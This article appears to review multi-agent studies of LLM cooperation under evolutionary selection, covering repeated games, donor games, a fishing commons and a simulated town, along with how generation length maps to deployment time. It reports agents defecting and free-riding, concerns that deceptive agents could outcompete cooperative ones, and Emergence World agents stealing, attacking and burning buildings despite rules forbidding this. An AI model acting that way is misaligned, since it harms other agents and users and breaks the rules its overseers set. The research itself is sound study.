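| Ending chance | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

These rates partly reflect the opponents each model met, and defectors soon dominated the 75% run. But that can't explain why Gemini almost stopped cooperating there. At an ending chance of 75%, about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves, which a player makes before seeing anything of its opponent. Gemini cooperated in at most about 3% of them. It was responding to the stated ending chance by cooperating less, which the payoffs favour when a match is likely to end soon. The cause of the smaller drop between 10% and 25% is less certain,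 because the opponents in the 10% run changed as the Bayesian agent spread.

GPT-4o mini made only 194 moves in the run at 75% before it died out, but these are enough to show that it didn't switch to defection as Gemini did. Payne and Alloui-Cros call its play in that run "pure, unconditional cooperation", which slightly overstates it, since GPT-4o mini retaliated five times after an opponent had exploited it.

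The models also differed clearly in how readily they forgave. In the three-company run, Claude cooperated 63% of the time in the round after an opponent had exploited it, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. The exact figures don't carry over to other opponents, though. In the plain 10% run, which had the same ending chance, GPT-4o mini forgave only 16% of the time. To predict how it would do in a new population, a tester would have to measure its play against the agents in that population.

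## Applying the result to AI agents in use

A tester who knows where a population would settle still has to ask whether it would get there while people are using these agents.

One view is that the long-run outcome matters most, because selection will eventually produce it. On this view, a good tournament result offers little reassurance if copying will later undo it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner worry that if deceptive agents keep outcompeting cooperative ones, deployed agents could drift towards exploitation whatever their original goals. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes argue that deployed language models already meet the conditions for evolution, because their behaviour varies, new agents learn from earlier ones, and users favour the agents that get results.

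The opposing view is that real populations never have time to settle, because companies replace models, users rewrite their instructions and platforms change their rules. Each change alters the payoffs, so the long-run outcome calculated for last year's models may never occur.

### How long is a generation?

Which view fits depends partly on how long a generation lasts in real time. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a generation could end when some users switch to a different agent, or when companies replace models and prompts that perform poorly. There would be 52 generations a year if users revised their choice every week, but four if each generation were a quarterly model release.

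| Length of run | With weekly revisions | With quarterly releases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 generations (Vallinder and Hughes) | 10 weeks | 2.5 years |
| 1,000 steps (Tewolde and colleagues) | 19 years | 250 years |
| 2,000 generations (Willis and colleagues, 2026) | 38 years | 500 years |

Nobody should read the last two rows as forecasts. Willis and colleagues set out to show where copying leads, not how soon.

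Users may feel the effects of copying long before the end of such a run, though. Suppose that in the 2026 study the selfish instruction always earned 0.05 more than the collective one, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. Under the study's copying and mutation rules, the selfish share would grow from 50% to 80% in about 67 generations, or about 15 months with weekly revisions and 17 years with quarterly releases. With a lead of 0.2, it would take about 15 generations, or less than four months with weekly revisions and almost four years with quarterly releases. The lasting outcome can therefore matter to someone planning a year ahead, but only if users switch often or the payoff gap is large.

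The same calculation can also support the opposing view. In the earlier replicator run that starts with 70% always cooperate, always defect becomes the most common strategy in generation 6, and tit for tat overtakes it in generation 18. If users revise weekly and new models arrive after 13 weeks, always defect will make up 77% of the population by then. Users will have seen cooperation collapse, but the recovery will still be five weeks away and may never happen if the new models change the payoffs.

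That temporary state also becomes the starting mix for what follows, so a tester who evaluates the new models from equal shares would start from the wrong mix.

### Choosing a horizon for the decision at hand

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what will happen until the next major change. If users revise weekly and the model will be in use for a year, the relevant horizon is about 52 generations. The designer of a marketplace or a communication protocol has a longer horizon, because the rules may outlast many models. That designer needs runs in which new types keep arriving, since a run with a fixed list of today's models is a poor guide however long it lasts.

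Willis and colleagues took the selfish and collective programs written by each model and tested them together in every possible proportion, with 200 random draws per proportion. In their public goods game, welfare collapsed for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini when the collective share fell to around 40%. Welfare stayed fairly high for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite even when every program had the selfish instruction. A developer can use such results for any mix that users might create next month, without predicting how copying would change the mix over 2,000 generations.

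The same test can reveal problems unrelated to selection. In the common-stock game with groups of 64, Gemini's programs reached only half the possible welfare even when every program had the collective instruction.

### Ten generations of the donor game

Programs written before a match keep the same rules as the population changes, but language models that choose each move during play can respond to information about other agents, so their behaviour may change during a run.

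Vallinder and Hughes tested live agents in a donor game. Twelve agents each started with 10 units of a resource. In every round, half were donors, and each recipient got twice what its donor gave. No two agents met twice, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation. A donor saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

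After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game started again. The researchers ran each generation's game twice so that every agent was a recipient in one of the two final rounds. Otherwise, survival would have depended partly on who received the last donation.

Each of the three models had five runs of ten generations. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average rose over the generations. The charts of single runs go up to about 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 40 for GPT-4o. Agents that always gave everything would have averaged 30,720 units.

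Runs of the same model also differed. Claude built up cooperation in three runs and failed in two. In the successful runs, the first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum of early generosity to avoid mutual defection. This would be like the threshold that tit for tat needs to spread among defectors. But even if early generosity made no difference, the two failures would have the two lowest opening figures by chance one time in ten. A better test would start many runs at chosen levels of generosity and compare the outcomes.

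The researchers also write that Claude "reliably" generates cooperative communities, but three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Letting agents spend resources to punish a recipient helped more of Claude's runs succeed but lowered Gemini's average, because Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters.

Ten generations are enough to show that these three models developed differently at first, but not that Claude's cooperation would last. Several of Gemini's runs improved for a while before what the researchers call a "cooperation crash", and a Claude run could also have crashed if it had continued past the tenth generation. All five GPT-4o runs declined, so the direction is fairly clear, although the changes were tiny in absolute terms.

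Cost doesn't fully explain the short runs. Ten generations cost $10.21 with Claude but nine cents with Gemini, so 100 Gemini runs of 100 generations each would have cost about $90. Those runs would have shown whether societies recover after a crash.

### Selection or rewriting?

Even a lasting rise in donations wouldn't prove that selection caused it. New agents in the donor game modify the survivors' strategies, and a model might tend to make any strategy it reads a little more generous. Donations could then rise even if the survivors were chosen at random.

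Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility themselves. In the runs they examined, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The evidence for selection is weaker. In six of the ten generations of Claude's best run, the survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out, but ten coin tosses would give six or more heads about 38% of the time.

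*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) deals with this problem by adding a neutral condition, in which agents change from one generation to the next without selection. Any trend that also appears there must come from something other than selection. The agents in this market don't know its rules, so they can't plan for survival. In the donor game, agents learn from their instructions that the best-performing half will survive.

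If selection drives the trend, a forecast has to account for how closely users follow scores. If rewriting drives it, the trend could continue even when users ignore scores, as long as new agents learn from old ones.

### What 100 generations can show

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026) describes a run ten times as long, at 100 generations. Fifty GPT-4o agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks that determine who plays whom. Their strategies are prompts in English, French or Hindi, which spread and mutate during the run.

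Cooperation persisted in all three languages and in every type of network. It was highest in scale-free networks, where a few agents have many connections and most have few. It fluctuated widely in complete networks, where everyone plays everyone, and in star networks, where everyone plays one central agent. The French populations were the most volatile, the Hindi ones drifted towards defection, and the English ones kept a balanced mix of strategies.

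If agents are revised weekly, 100 generations last almost two years. That is long enough to inform many deployment decisions, so "persisted for 100 generations" is a useful finding. The study's phrase "long-term" is harder to justify if it means a lasting outcome. A population that is drifting towards defection hasn't settled, and if cooperation swings widely, the result depends on when the tester measures it.

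Slow drift could also take up much of the run. In a Moran process with 50 agents of equal score, a newcomer that takes over does so in 2,450 steps on average, or 49 generations of 50 replacements. In the cycle that Imhof and colleagues found, drift from tit for tat to unconditional cooperation exposes a cooperative population to defectors. A run of 100 generations could easily end before one such cycle finished. Networks can make drift faster or slower, so a tester would have to work out the time for each network.

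Other live tests suggest that language affects cooperation. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models played a ten-round public goods game in English and Vietnamese. Cooperation in English tended to start higher and decline smoothly, while cooperation in Vietnamese often dropped steeply in the first few rounds and ended lower. To attribute a difference in cooperation over many generations to language, a tester would need several runs per language and a gap larger than the usual variation between runs in the same language.

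### A shared lake with a 50-round limit

In some studies, agents adapt within a single long run rather than over generations. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), ten agents fished in a shared lake. In each round, they decided how hard to fish, could give up some of their own payoff to punish others, learned how some others had done, and voted on a common rule. The instructions left out how catches affected future stocks, so the agents had to learn this from experience.

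A run ended when the fish stock collapsed or the first agent starved, and the researchers stopped every remaining run after 50 rounds. They chose this limit to control costs and because most populations in early trials had collapsed by about then. They tested seven models, with ten runs per condition.

When the stock regrew quickly, DeepSeek-R1 survived significantly longer than every other model and often reached the 50-round limit. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds. The limit makes DeepSeek-R1's average survival time too low, because runs stopped at round 50 might have continued for one more round or for hundreds. The conclusion that DeepSeek-R1 lasted longer still holds, since the limit could only have reduced its lead.

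The runs are too short to show that DeepSeek-R1's agents had found a sustainable way to fish. Their efficiency levelled off after 15 to 20 rounds, but after round 40 they cautiously began to fish harder. The stock might have supported this, or it might have collapsed later, for example in round 70. Gupta and colleagues' simulations with simple rule-based agents show how a late collapse can happen. When penalties were weak, behaviour could look stable until the damage to the stock had built up. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their short runs may not capture how norms develop over the long term.

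When the stock regrew slowly, most models' games collapsed early. Of the seven models, only Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o differed significantly from each other, so a ranking of the models in this condition would mostly reflect chance.

The researchers also removed parts of the set-up for three of the models. Societies lasted 16 rounds on average with neither voting nor information about others' success, 18 with only the information, and 27 with only voting. Societies that started out selfish and had only voting lasted 38 rounds. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents that can only learn from others' success may imitate short-term winners, especially in societies that start out selfish. If those winners are overfishing, imitation could spread overfishing before the damage to the stock appears.

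### Fifteen days in a simulated town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the longest unattended run among these live experiments, had no selection. It put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days, where they needed resources to stay alive. The agents could make rules by voting. They could also steal, attack one another and set buildings on fire, although the rules prohibited all three.

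Four towns each ran on a single model, and a fifth mixed all four.

| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Recorded crime |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rose quickly until all the agents had died |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off |

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the broad outcomes were consistent, but their figures come from one run per town. They conclude that the towns converged to distinct "attractor states". That conclusion is convincing for the two towns where everyone died, because new agents could join only if the residents voted for them, so an empty town would stay empty. The Gemini town hadn't settled, since crime was still rising at a nearly constant rate on day 15. In the mixed town, crime may have levelled off partly because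 seven of the ten agents had died.

The researchers also note that the towns had clearly diverged within the first week, and suggest that early data could predict later outcomes. To test this, they would have to make predictions from the first week of new runs and compare them with the eventual outcomes. A pattern found in five towns after the outcomes were known can't show how often such predictions would be wrong.

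Grok's agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with one another, but in 0.4% when they lived with other models. The comparison includes only one mixed run, with three Grok agents, so the size of the change is uncertain. But if a model behaves differently depending on which other models are present, its payoffs will change as the population changes, and any method that relies on a fixed payoff table, such as a replicator calculation, may lead to the wrong outcome. A tester can check this by measuring the agents again in the population that the calculation predicts.

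### Why selection helped in one study and hurt in another

Selection brought six models close to full cooperation in the repeated games of *CoopEval*, but it left mostly selfish agents and low welfare in the large groups of the 2026 study by Willis and colleagues. The two studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Tewolde and colleagues | Willis and colleagues (2026) | Tested separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
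| Partners | Same partners throughout, with each one's moves visible | Anonymous, with only the number of cooperators visible | Partly, but without selection |
| Group size | 2 or 3 | 4 or 64 | Yes, but incentives changed too |
| Strategies | Six models choosing live, all told to maximise their own points | Programs by three models, with selfish or collective instructions | No |
| Mutation | None | 0.25% per gene in each generation | No |

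An agent with one visible partner can respond to a defection by defecting against that partner, but an agent that stops cooperating in an anonymous group harms everyone, including those still cooperating.

Tewolde and colleagues tested part of this difference. In one version of their games, players changed partners every round but could see each new partner's record. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), an evenly mixed population scored 0.32, compared with 0.59 when partners stayed the same. When players could also see the records of their partner's past partners, the score fell to 0.23. The models used these records poorly, cooperating less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

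Changing partners therefore lowered cooperation before any selection took place. Tewolde and colleagues could not build a suitable payoff table for games with changing partners, so it is unknown whether selection would have raised cooperation again. Partners also change in the donor game, where cooperation grew in three of Claude's five runs, but rewriting may have caused some or all of that growth.

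**Group size.** Willis and colleagues ran the same games with groups of 4 and 64, and the large groups did much worse. This is the clearest evidence about any of the differences. But in the public goods game, a larger group also lowers a contributor's return on each unit contributed, from 0.5 in a group of 4 to 0.03 in a group of 64. A tester could separate the two effects by multiplying contributions by 32 instead of 2 in the large group, which would bring the return back to 0.5.

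A contributor in *CoopEval*'s three-player public goods game also gets back 0.5, so the immediate temptation to defect is the same as in the other study's groups of four. Yet selection led to near-full cooperation in one study and about two-thirds of the possible welfare in the other, so something other than that temptation must explain the difference.

How agents respond to defectors could partly explain the result. Suppose three agents in a group of four contribute whenever at least one other agent contributed in the previous round. On average, the collective programs of Claude and GPT-5.4 Mini were close to this rule. A fourth agent that never contributes gets 2.5 points a round, or 50 over 20 rounds. If all four contributed every round, each would get only 40, so users have a reason to copy the free rider.

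The three agents could instead contribute only if all the others did in the previous round, which is closer to Gemini's collective programs. The free rider would then get 2.5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 21.5. Agents in groups without a free rider would still earn 40 each, so free riders would die out when rare. Agents can therefore retaliate effectively without knowing who defected, at least in a small group.

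Conditional cooperation works much less well in large groups than in small ones. If 9% of users are selfish, a collective agent in a group of four has three collective partners about 75% of the time. In a group of 64, the other 63 agents are all collective only about once in 380 groups. In groups that large, agents with the strict rule would almost always stop cooperating, while agents with the lenient rule would keep supporting free riders.

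Mutation makes this worse by constantly adding selfish agents. *CoopEval* has no mutation, so the population share of models that do badly can shrink to almost nothing, and they can stop disrupting the others. Neither study tested how much mutation matters. A tester could add 0.25% mutation to the formula in *CoopEval*, or set mutation to zero in the 2026 study. Neither change would require new moves or programs from a language model.

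Differences in selection strength are a less likely explanation, because large groups remained riskier when Willis and colleagues varied it. The two studies also used fairly similar selection strengths. When one type's payoff leads another's by 5% of the payoff range, their relative shares change by about 1.5% per step in the prisoner's dilemma of *CoopEval* and by about 2.5% per generation in the 2026 study.

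The two results are consistent. Selection favours whatever earns more, and in *CoopEval* it also lowered cooperation when models played only one round. Cooperation spread when a defector lost more from its partners' response than it gained from defecting. Anyone applying these results to a real system should therefore check whether its agents can recognise one another, how many agents share each resource, and how they respond to a defector.

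### What to report

Readers can judge whether a result applies to their own agents only if the report gives the details the result depends on. The table lists the minimum details to include, using the replicator run with 70% always cooperate as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Ending rule | A 10% chance of ending after each round, known to the players, with no cap |
| Population size | Unlimited, so a type can have any share above zero |
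| Starting mix | 70% always cooperate, 10% always defect, 20% tit for tat |
| Mutation | None, and no other types can enter |
| Stopping rule | A fixed length of 20 generations |
| Unfinished runs | The only run, with always defect at 17.7% and still falling |
| Leader at several times | Always cooperate at generation 5, always defect at 10, tit for tat at 20 |

Readers need both the generation 10 result and the last leader to see the collapse in the middle and the recovery after it. They can also see from the entry on unfinished runs that always defect hadn't yet disappeared, although in this case it eventually does.

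A report should give both the ending rule in the players' instructions and the one the program follows, if they differ. It should also give the mutation rate and list the types that mutation can introduce. When chance affects the outcome, it should give the number of runs and show how much their results differed, since an average alone would have hidden the two failures among Claude's donor-game societies.

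Studies meant to inform decisions about deployed agents should also report what a generation represents and how long it might last. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the leader at generation 10 will matter for ten weeks or for two and a half years.

It helps to put the limits next to the main finding. In their study of coordination among language-model agents, deCurto and deZarza (2026) state in the same sentence as their conclusion that they tested up to 80 agents, a run length of 50, three games and single shocks of up to 15%.
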